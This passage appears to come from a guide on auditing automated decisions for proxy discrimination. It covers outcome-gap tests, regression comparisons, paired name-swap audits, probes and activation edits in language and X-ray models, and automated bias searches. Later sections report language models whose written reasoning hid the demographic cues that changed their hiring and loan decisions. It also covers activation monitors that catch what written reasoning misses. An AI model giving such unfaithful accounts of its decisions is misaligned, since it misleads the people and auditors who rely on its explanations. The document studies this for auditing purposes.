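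The definition also doesn't depend on why the program gives the postcode its weight. If northern claims were 120 higher only because of theft, and the two groups cost the insurer the same, it would still run the same program on the same population and get the same two numbers. Datta and colleagues therefore use their method only to find the proxy, and leave people to decide whether its use is appropriate.

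### What the theorem means for outside auditors

The definition depends on steps inside the program, which an outside auditor usually cannot see. Datta and colleagues looked for a definition based on input-output behaviour alone and proved that no satisfactory one exists. They started from four reasonable requirements:

1. If a program receives the variable and its output responds to it, the program uses the variable.
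2. If a program uses the variable, it still does so after a programmer replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value.
3. Adding or removing an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
4. A program whose inputs carry no information about the variable does not use it.

The proof uses three yes-or-no variables. Let d be the protected attribute, split evenly in the population, let x be a fair coin flip, and let y record whether x and d differ. Any two of these are independent. One program receives y and d and outputs whether they differ. Its output responds to d, so by the first requirement it uses d. A programmer can calculate y from x and d, so by the second requirement a program that receives x and d, calculates y and compares it with d also uses d. But this second program always outputs x. Its output never responds to d, so by the third requirement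 deleting d must not change the verdict that it uses d. After the deletion, the program just copies a coin flip unrelated to d, so by the fourth requirement it does not use d, which contradicts that verdict.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining proxy use so that it depends on how a program is written. For example, an insurer's program might infer each customer's group, add 50 to the price for anyone it places in group B, and subtract the 50 on the next line. This program has proxy use under their definition. The same program without those two lines does not, even though both give every customer the same price.

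An outsider who can only submit applications and read the answers therefore cannot establish proxy use in this sense. The theorem concerns only what can serve as a definition of use, so an outsider can still establish narrower facts, such as that two groups receive different outcomes or that changing the name on an application changes the answer.

### Gaps in outcomes

The test that needs the least access compares outcomes between groups, using only a record of decisions and a group label for each person. American employment regulators divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If the ratio is below 0.8, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule, and the difference is statistically significant, they call it adverse impact.

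Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the rule to 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All of the applicants had played online games that one vendor, pymetrics, had built to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. Applicants the model did not recommend were unlikely to reach a human reviewer.

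Across all positions together, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The impact ratio is 0.90, so the vendor passes. American guidelines apply the rule job by job, however, and when the researchers did the same, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for general readers, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but in the paper this figure is the share of applications.)

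Pooling positions hides such gaps because they can cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Testing positions separately can produce false positives, because some of the hundreds of positions will fail by chance. Without a correction for chance failures, the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. Missing data probably caused some gaps to be missed, since about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the analysis excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported theirs.

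The size of a gap also depends on whom the auditor compares. In the postcode example, members of B pay 72 more than members of A on average, but customers in the same area all pay the same. An auditor who treats the postcode as a legitimate factor, and so compares only customers in the same area, will find no gap. More generally, a deterministic system that does not receive the protected attribute will show no gap among people whose inputs are all identical. Comparing "similar" people is therefore informative only if the auditor leaves some inputs out of the definition of similar, and deciding which ones is partly a legal and moral choice.

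Even a large gap does not show which variable caused it. The pymetrics models received only measurements of how people played, not their names or race. A gap could arise because the models learned from current staff and so picked up employers' past hiring choices, because some game measures a skill the job needs, or because different people apply to different positions. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out that the cause matters for legal arguments, for an employer's business-necessity defence, and for choosing a repair.

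The absence of a gap is also weak evidence, as the masking retailer shows. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) gives a less devious example, in which someone tries to repair a racially biased policing model by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the group averages match. The biased model still determines the scores of the other members.

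Whether an unexplained gap should create legal liability is in dispute in the United States. A 2025 executive order questioned the doctrine of disparate impact, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal employment regulator sent the White House a proposal to review, which would withdraw the regulator's decades-old hiring guidelines. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states reply in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that the liability still applies and that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress.

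### The coefficient-shift test

An auditor can test whether an input stands in for group membership by fitting two regressions. The first predicts the outcome from the suspected proxy and the accepted factors, and the second adds the protected attribute. If the proxy's coefficient is smaller in the second regression, the first coefficient included some of the attribute's effect. Auditors took this comparison from *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011), which provides a framework for contested variables such as zip codes and credit scores.

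The test works well on claims data in the postcode example. With postcode alone, the postcode coefficient is 120. When group is added, the postcode coefficient falls to 0 and the group coefficient is 200. If theft adds 30 in the north, adding group lowers the postcode coefficient from 150 to 30. The remaining 30 is the postcode's own effect, and the other 120 came from its correlation with group.

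The same test finds no effect of group on quoted prices. The insurer's price is exactly 440 plus 120 for the north, so postcode explains it perfectly. Adding group leaves the postcode coefficient at 120 and gives group a coefficient of 0. This correctly describes the price list, because the insurer charges by postcode and nothing else. But the price list would look the same if theft accounted for the whole 120. The two cases differ in the claims, so no analysis of the prices can distinguish them, however many quotes the auditor collects.

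The test can also produce a false positive. Suppose the auditor doesn't know that the insurer prices on postcode, and suspects that it penalises renters. Three quarters of northerners rent and a quarter of southerners do, and within each area both groups rent at the same rate. A regression of price on renting gives a coefficient of 60, because renters tend to live in the north. Adding group reduces it to 42, because group is also correlated with where people live. This 30% drop looks like strong evidence that renting is a proxy for group, but the insurer doesn't use renting. The coefficient dropped because the auditor's regression left out postcode, which sets the price.

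Regulators have used both versions. According to Huang and Hooker, the US Federal Trade Commission ran the comparison on claims costs in 2007 to examine whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race. Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers applies the comparison to approvals and premium rates, and treats any shift in the coefficient of a non-traditional variable as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. An insurer whose prices depend only on variables in the regression would pass that test regardless of what those variables are proxies for.

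Claims data have their own problems. If the records understate one group's needs, as medical spending did in the hospital algorithm, the coefficients will be distorted too. The group coefficient may also reflect the effect of something unrecorded, such as the age of people's cars. Xin and colleagues found that imputed labels bias the coefficients as well.

### Thirty-four insurers and a faulty standard error

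Even where the coefficient does shift, the auditor has to decide whether the shift is larger than chance would produce. Huang and Hooker show that the usual calculation gets this wrong. Standard practice treats the two estimates as independent and adds their variances. But both regressions use the same prices for the same places, so a sample that pushes one coefficient up generally pushes the other up as well. The variance of the difference is

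$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi - \hat\phi') = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi, \hat\phi')$$

where the two coefficients are those of the suspected proxy without and with the protected attribute. Leaving out the last term makes the difference look far noisier than it is.

Huang and Hooker tested whether average claims cost in a zip code stood in for whether at least half its residents were non-white. They used premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers had quoted in 923 zip codes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with a 2016 Toyota Camry. For one insurer, Metropolitan Property & Casualty, the coefficient shifted by 12.5%. This shift was 1.3 standard errors from zero under the usual formula, which is not significant, and 15.7 under the corrected formula. The shift was significant for none of the 34 insurers under the usual formula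 and for all of them under the corrected one. For 16 insurers, it also exceeded 10%, the researchers' threshold for a shift large enough to matter.

These 16 results are much weaker evidence about the insurers than about the formula. The test used quoted prices, so it could not separate what the insurers learned about claims from what they learned about race. The regressions in Huang and Hooker's companion test of price gaps had only three explanatory variables and explained 44% of the variation in prices on average, so they could easily contain the error in the renting example. The variable tested was the average cost of claims in an area, which is about as legitimate a basis for an insurance price as exists. Huang and Hooker chose it because the public data contained no other rating variable.

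A second error affects ordinary gap tests. Textbook standard errors assume that the outcome includes random noise, but a pricing algorithm returns the same price every time it receives the same profile. The regression leaves unexplained only the part of the price formula that a straight line doesn't fit, and this part can be larger in minority areas than elsewhere. Huang and Hooker therefore use "sandwich" standard errors, which take into account the size of the misfit at each observation. For the 34 insurers, these ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the textbook figure. Because the textbook figure was too small for some insurers and too large for others, an auditor can't fix the problem by widening every margin of error by a fixed amount.

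Huang and Hooker also change what an insurer has to prove. A conventional test initially assumes there is no gap, so an insurer can pass because the sample is small, or fail because a huge sample detects a gap of a few cents. Equivalence testing, which they borrow from drug regulation, initially assumes the gap is at least as large as some tolerance. The insurer passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap falls within the tolerance. If the interval is too wide to show whether the gap is within the tolerance, the result is "insufficient information", and the auditor collects more data.

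Huang and Hooker set two tolerances, a difference of 5% of the average premium ($18.51 a year) and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. After adjusting for area claims cost and for being in Chicago, premiums in majority-minority zip codes were $34 to $158 higher, and every insurer failed. This result depended a good deal on the choice of tolerance. By their reported intervals, 17 of the 34 insurers met the ratio tolerance and failed only on the dollar amount.

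The data are averages by zip code. A white resident of a majority-minority zip code gets the same quote as a Black neighbour, so the gap between areas does not measure the gap between racial groups. The claims costs are also from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017. The insurance industry objected that an average over all insurers is a poor measure of the risk any one insurer faces. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by requiring insurers to provide individual policies and claims, and could then run the coefficient-shift test on claims.

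### Changing one cue at a time

If auditors can submit test cases, they can send the same case twice with only one cue changed, such as the name on a CV. They then don't have to rely on comparisons between people who may differ in unrecorded ways.

Economists developed this method to study human employers. Kline and colleagues ran the largest such study of first-round hiring in the United States, sending about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and using names as the cue for race. Bommasani and colleagues reanalyse this study. A human recruiter might notice two CVs that are identical except for the name, so researchers vary the other details and compare averages. When software treats each case separately, researchers can instead submit pairs that differ only in the cue. If the software is also deterministic, a single changed decision proves that its output depends on the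 cue, at least for that case.

To find out whether the cue favours one side, the auditor can use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs under two names each. In 60 pairs the system accepts the first name and rejects the second, in 30 it does the reverse, and in 910 both names get the same answer. The test ignores the 910 and asks whether the other 90 split more unevenly than coin flips would:

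$$\frac{(60 - 30)^2}{60 + 30} = 10$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and if the name made no difference on balance, a value of 10 or more would occur about once in 600 audits. Ignoring the pairing would have hidden the result. If the system accepted 500 of the 1,000 CVs under the first name, and therefore 470 under the second, a standard comparison of two unrelated samples would give a value of only 1.8. Ignoring the pairing is the same mistake as adding the variances in the coefficient-shift test.

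The number of changed decisions matters as well as their balance. If 45 decisions had changed in each direction, McNemar's statistic would be 0, although 9% of decisions would still have depended on the name. In the extreme case of the masking retailer, replacing vitamins and lotion with camping gear in a customer's purchase history would stop the advertisements for customers who look at them and start them for customers who don't. Every decision would change, and the changes would cancel. An auditor who counts the changed decisions will detect the masking without seeing any code, as long as the auditor thinks to test those products.

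Some systems, including many language models, can give different answers to identical inputs. To measure how often this happens, the auditor has to submit some cases twice without changing them. The pairs also need to be reasonably independent, because a thousand pairs made from 20 CVs provide little evidence about how the system treats other CVs. Programs can now generate many varied pairs, so this is less of a constraint than it was.

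Establishing what the cue stands for is harder. A name associated with Black Americans may also suggest a social class, a religion or a decade of birth, or may be rarer in the system's training data. The experiment shows that the decision depends on the name. To conclude that it depends on race, the auditor also needs to test several names for each group, matched as closely as possible on class and rarity, and to include pairs in which both names belong to the same group. If swapping one common white name for another changes as many decisions as swapping a white name for a Black one, the system is sensitive to names but possibly not to race.

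Changing only the name can also miss real dependence on race, because it measures only the effect of the name. A system that infers race from the address, school and writing style will treat both versions alike, since those stay the same. Changing everything associated with race at once avoids this problem, but the two applicants then differ in ways that may matter for the job, so the measured effect includes that of any real differences in qualifications.

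For some systems, no suitable cue exists. For example, nobody knows how to make a record of someone playing the pymetrics games look as if a person of another race had played them. Pairs can also be unrealistic. An application with a northern postcode but a southern school, doctor and employer may be unlike anything in the training data, so the system's response to it may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

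### Searching the program for proxies

An auditor with access to the program can look for proxy use directly. Datta and colleagues propose an algorithm that calculates how strongly every expression in the program is associated with the protected attribute and how much it influences the output, then reports the expressions that reach a set threshold on both measures. With so many expressions tested, some will look like proxies by chance, so the method checks its findings on separate data.

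In one trial, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on an Indonesian survey to predict women's use of contraception, without including religion as an input. Their detection algorithm found an influential step in the tree that was closely associated with religion, and most of the association came from a single condition, below-average education. In another trial, a model predicted which Portuguese school students would fail a class, and the step associated with drinking alcohol was whether a student studied for at most five hours a week. Datta and colleagues consider study time an acceptable basis for offering help, since it is plainly relevant to grades, but think the step in the contraception model could be a concern in an advertising system. The algorithm returned the same kind of finding in both cases, and people had to judge how relevant the input was to the decision.

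Searching expressions one by one can miss a proxy made of many parts. For linear models, Yeom and colleagues address this by treating any combination that includes some fraction, from none to all, of each term as a possible proxy. They measure association by squared correlation and influence by the combination's share of the variance in the output. An efficient optimisation method finds the strongest proxies without trying every combination, and the auditor can exempt an input whose use is justified. The postcode has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1 on these measures, compared with 0.16 and 0.5 on the earlier measures, so a threshold chosen for one version of the definition can't be used for the other.

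Both methods need the protected attribute for a representative sample of people, and an owner who hands over the program and doesn't try to evade the test. Datta and colleagues expect that this will usually mean an internal auditor or a trusted third party. Their implementation can also miss a large group of weak proxies that matter only in combination. This problem is severe in neural networks, where a variable may be spread over thousands of internal values, none of which is a strong proxy alone. In principle one can write out a network as a program and search its expressions, but the program would be too large for this to be practical.

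## Testing whether the model represents the variable internally

An auditor with access to a neural network can read its internal state instead of searching its expressions. The network processes each case in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers called activations. A probe combines these activations, so it can find a variable that no single activation reveals.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts from the total whether the person belongs to the group. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. An auditor can delete that direction from the activations, or push them along it, and see whether the model's decisions change.

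### Training a probe

The auditor first runs the model on labelled cases and saves the activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model, to find out whether it forms an internal estimate of its user's traits. Real conversations with labelled users were scarce, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of a stated age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. After the user's final message, they added "I think the age of this user is", or the same words with another trait in place of age, and saved the activations at its last word.

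Linear probes were trained on 80% of the conversations and tested on the other 20%. At the best layer, their accuracy was 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. As in the test of the inputs, held-out cases guard against memorisation only if all of one person's records fall on the same side of the split.

Keeping the probe linear also makes it much less able to work out the group by itself. The early layers of a network carry most of the information in the inputs, so a flexible probe could infer the group from them even if the model does not. The auditor would then only have repeated the test of whether the inputs reveal the variable. Chen and colleagues found that probe accuracy generally rose with depth, which suggests that their probes were not just picking up the raw text.

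Even a linear probe has thousands of weights, and may succeed by recognising particular words or places. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They studied probes for parts of speech, and trained a second probe on a control task in which every word had a fixed label chosen at random. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

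$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the auditor can't tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant features if selectivity is low.

How the auditor randomises the labels determines what the control rules out. Shuffling them across all cases should bring the held-out score down to chance, and a higher score points to a fault in the procedure. Any detection method is worth testing on data that contains nothing to detect. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, combines 13 methods of detecting reliance on attributes such as sex or race, and three of them gave a false positive every time on such data.

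A stricter control shuffles the real labels only among cases that share some obvious feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict a language model's success from its internal state at some position in its reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. Shuffling labels within each position preserves those rates but removes any other relationship between the internal state and success. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

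The insurer that prices on postcode alone would fail the same control. A probe on its model would predict group with an AUC of 0.80. If the auditor shuffled the group labels among customers in the same area, the north would still be 80% B and the AUC would still be 0.80. The model therefore represents the postcode but no further information about group.

Scores on a control task with random labels depend on the network's activations as well as on the probe, so they do not completely isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that these scores fell substantially when the probes ran on a network with random weights. An auditor should therefore also run the real probe on an untrained network of the same design. This comparison changed how researchers interpreted a well-known result in medical imaging.

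### Whether X-ray models that encode race also use it

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) disputes a conclusion that Gichoya and colleagues drew from their work on recognising race in medical scans. Gichoya's team froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's activations. The new layer succeeded, and they concluded that such models probably pick up cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

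Glocker and colleagues repeated this test on four networks that had the same design but were trained differently, using a public dataset of 127,118 chest X-rays. The figures are AUCs for telling each group from the others.

| What the network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only, to detect disease | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
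| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed a medical image, so it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. Yet a probe could predict race from its activations about as well as from those of the disease models. Most of the signal was recoverable even from a network with random weights. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the probed information.

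The "necessary" part holds for the last layer because the disease score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so if no weighted sum distinguishes the groups, the score can't either. It does not hold for earlier layers, because later steps can combine their activations in ways a linear probe misses.

Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease model used race. In the model's activations, the main direction of variation separated sick patients from healthy ones, and race showed no obvious pattern along it. The model had wrongly cleared Black patients of disease somewhat more often than others, but this gap disappeared once the researchers resampled the test patients so that the groups matched in age and rates of disease. For fluid around the lungs, the model still did worse on Black patients after resampling. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models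 used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak relationships.

A more direct test is to change how strongly a model encodes the attribute and measure how its errors change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, gave a disease-prediction model a second output that predicted the patient's age. During training, they either rewarded the shared layers for making age easy to predict or penalised them for it, to varying degrees. They trained 125 models this way for each dataset and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly were also less fair.

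The strength of a model's age encoding is a poor measure of the harm it does, because its effect on fairness depends on the training data. When Brown and colleagues removed the age difference between sick and healthy patients from the data, age encoding had no systematic effect on fairness, but when they exaggerated the difference to 11 years, fairness depended strongly on it. Among models that encoded age equally well, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of patient age with the first dataset and by 47% with the second.

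Their results on race support Gichoya's concern in at least one case. In models that detect an enlarged heart, stronger encoding of race was correlated with larger gaps in error rates between Black and White patients (a rank correlation of 0.47), and some of the fairer models were just as accurate. A skin model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but varying how strongly it encoded age did not systematically change that gap.

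In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to detect disease in X-rays and in images of skin and eyes encode age, race and sex, and concluded that this encoding leads to fairness gaps. Brown's results suggest that it does so in only some models, so an auditor has to test each one.

The latest large comparison, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. No model was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones for one race than for another. But when all patients shared the same cut-off, false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The same pattern appeared with a randomly initialised network, so training the network on medical images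 does not create the gap. The models may still use race, because random networks also preserve information about it and the classifier on top could have learned to use that information. Even so, a hospital might be able to narrow the gap by adjusting the cut-off, without changing how the network encodes race.

### Changing the activations

Brown's method requires training many models. An auditor with one finished model can instead edit its activations while it runs. Write h for the list of activations and u for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The product h · u measures how far the activations extend along u, and subtracting that part removes it:

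$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose an insurer's network has two activations in its last layer and sets the price at 400 + 20h₁ + 10h₂. A probe for group B finds the direction u = (0.8, 0.6). One member of B has activations (5, 0) and so pays 500. Here h · u = 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 4, and the projection gives

$$h' = (5, 0) - 4 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, -2.4)$$

The new price is 412, a fall of 88. Almost any large change to the activations will affect the price, so the auditor needs a comparison. Moving the same distance, 4, at right angles to u gives (2.6, 3.2) and a price of 484, a fall of only 16. With thousands of activations there are many more directions to compare, so the auditor tries many random ones to see whether moving along the probe's direction changes the price unusually much.

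Projecting out a random direction is a fair comparison only if it changes the activations about as much as projecting out the probe's direction. Activations usually extend very little along a random direction, so removing it hardly changes them. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) therefore includes random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

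Deleting the direction can also exaggerate the effect. If members of A average 2 along u and members of B average 4, deletion sets the value to zero, which is below both averages, and the network may never have processed a customer like that. Moving this customer from 4 to A's average of 2 lowers the price by 44, half as much as the deletion did. This better estimates how much the difference between the groups along u affects the price. To shift activations along u by a chosen amount N, the auditor uses h′ = h + Nu.

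### A chat model's estimate of its user

Chen and colleagues used shifts of this kind to test whether the chat model's estimate of its user affected its answers. For each of the four traits, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, each with the activations shifted towards a different value of the trait, such as "female" and "male". GPT-4 then had to identify which answer came from which shift. It was right on 100% of the questions for age and education, 97% for socioeconomic status and 93% for gender. Guessing would give 50% for each trait.

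When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its estimate of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that no direct flights were available, a change that would have mattered to a real customer.

These directions came from a second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues trained on the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence about the user. The first set predicted the traits slightly better, but its directions changed the answers less reliably, succeeding on 80% of the gender questions. The most accurate probe therefore does not always give the best direction for changing a variable, and an auditor who tests only that probe may underestimate the variable's influence.

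The experiment shows that the model's answers can depend on these directions. It is less clear how much they do in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions for their sensitivity and decided how strongly to shift the activations. An auditor would want to measure how much activations differ between real users and shift them by no more than that.

### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

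Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, combined the paired-application test with an edit to the models' activations. They took real CVs from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and they averaged the results across the four warnings.

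Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points when they tested four open models with a simple prompt, so an auditor who ran only that test would have passed the models. When they added a real company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, and every significant gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men.

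The models' written reasoning did not reveal the influence. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic cue changed, but its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender.

To edit the activations, Karvonen and Marks took the difference between the average activations for the two groups, using a separate set of artificial scenarios, and turned it into a direction u at each layer. They then moved every activation to the midpoint b between the two groups' averages along u:

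$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

In the insurance example, b is 3, so the customer at 4 moves by 1 and the price falls by 22. In the hiring test, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and were usually below 1 point.

A smaller gap isn't enough to show that the edit removed the influence of race, because a model that rejects everybody also has no gap. Two checks make it unlikely that the edit simply broke the models. In settings where the models had been unbiased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral and 0.5 in Gemma-2, though by 1.1 and 3.7 in two versions of Gemma-3.

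Karvonen and Marks also removed the candidates' names and instead added membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same cities. The models again favoured the candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. A college also suggests prestige and other things, so this gap alone would not show that race was responsible. But the same edit reduced the gap, and its directions came from scenarios that never involved these colleges, so the models probably inferred race from the college and used it. This is close to the evidence that the definition of proxy use requires.

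### How interventions mislead

A model can store a variable more than once. Jiang gives a minimal example, a network whose two activations both equal the variable y, so that h = (y, y). If a probe uses only the first activation, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second activation. The deletion does great damage if the model's later layers use the first copy and none if they use the second. Either way, the auditor hasn't found out what the model would do without the variable, because one copy remains.

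Jiang found the same problem in networks trained on simple tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting the probe's direction reduced some models' accuracy on the task by nearly a third and barely affected others, but in every case tested, a new probe trained afterward was as accurate as the original. The remedy is to delete one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all those directions together reduced the accuracy of two larger pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. An auditor who deletes a single direction and sees no change may therefore be badly wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the variable.

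Nonlinear encodings remain even after this procedure. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed the linear traces of sex, race and age from the activations of two X-ray models and trained new disease classifiers on what remained. In one model, the AUC of a linear probe for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a probe with one extra layer still reached 0.994.

Removing only part of the information still affected decisions. In the other model, the classifiers missed disease more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, and the removal reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but that drop could be due to chance. A change in decisions after partial removal is evidence that the classifiers used the removed information. If decisions don't change, the classifiers may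 still be using the nonlinear part, which this test doesn't examine.

An edit can also destroy abilities unrelated to the variable. When Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender directions to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. Milder damage could change the model's decisions and be mistaken for evidence that the model uses the variable. The auditor should therefore measure performance on unrelated tasks after every edit.

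A probe learns to detect whatever its labels measure. In Chen's artificial conversations, GPT-4 could not reliably identify a user's education unless the conversation stated it. The education probe may therefore have learned how language models portray less educated people, which may differ from how those people write. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary gender category after finding gender identity confused with sexual orientation in the generated conversations. A probe trained on race labels imputed from surnames and addresses could likewise detect surnames and addresses instead of race. Testing the probe on a smaller set of people who reported their own race would expose some of these errors.

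Interest in internal measurements is growing despite these problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful sooner. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Since these tools still need improvement and evaluation, an auditor should give the experiments on decisions more weight than a probe's score.

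## Searching for influences nobody has named

Swapping names, imputing race and training a probe all require the auditor to choose a variable to test. An auditor can easily miss a real influence that they haven't thought of. Few people, for example, would have thought to check whether Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their apartment number contained a letter. To find such influences, the auditor has to generate many candidate variables and then test them without mistaking chance patterns for real effects.

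### Letting a model propose the suspects

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate this search for language models that make yes-or-no decisions. The auditor needs only the model's answers and the reasoning it writes before them. The search has six steps:

1. A program sorts the cases into 10 clusters by similarity of meaning and picks three cases from each.
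2. A language model reads these 30 cases and proposes concepts that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's religion. It never receives the decisions themselves.
3. Another language model rewrites each test case twice, once to make a concept present and once to remove or reverse it.
4. The model under audit decides both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other.
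5. The program drops any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped cases.
6. A correction makes the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number of concepts tested.

Another model checks the rewrites and rejects concepts whose two versions differ in more than the concept itself. This check removed 42% of the concepts. For the hiring task, the check and the removal of duplicates reduced 260 proposals to 90. Testing starts with 200 cases per concept and doubles the number at each stage. It stops early for concepts that clearly succeed or have almost no chance of succeeding, which saves about a third of the cost.

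### Correcting for the number of tests

If an auditor tests 100 concepts that have no effect, each at the 5% level, about five will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The auditor then tests each concept at the 0.05% level, which keeps the probability of even one false alarm in the whole search at 5% or less.

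In the earlier example of CVs submitted under two names, McNemar's statistic was 10, above the threshold of 3.84 for a single planned test. In a search over 100 concepts, the threshold rises to 12.1, so the same result would not be significant.

The correction therefore makes small effects harder to find. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate the smallest effect that a test on 1,600 pairs can detect with 80% probability if a fifth of the decisions flip. It is 3.1 percentage points for a single test and 4.6 points at the 0.1% significance level that a search over 50 concepts requires.

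An auditor who only wants leads can use a looser rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported instead of the chance of any false finding. The auditor ranks the m concepts from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the concept had no effect) and accepts the first k, where k is the largest rank whose p-value is at most 0.05k/m.

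### Spanish, formal writing and religion

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models chose whom to interview from 1,336 CVs, and decided on 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. All seven models date from 2025, so current models may have different biases.

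The 21 searches found 52 effects of between 1.5 and 6.0 points, though many were variants of the same concept. With the correction, chance should account for only about one of the 52. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minority applicants. Karvonen and Marks had found the same directions when testing influences they had chosen themselves.

Some of the findings were new. QwQ-32B chose candidates for interview 4.0 points more often when their CVs mentioned Spanish, which the job description did not ask for. Both Gemma models approved loan applications written in formal language more often than casual ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Those two models and Gemini also favoured applications without grammatical errors.

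In another loan test, the two versions of each application had identical finances and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 inputs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed between versions. In one pair, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version, but in the other it reasoned that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

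### Small effects, artificial edits and the proposer's imagination

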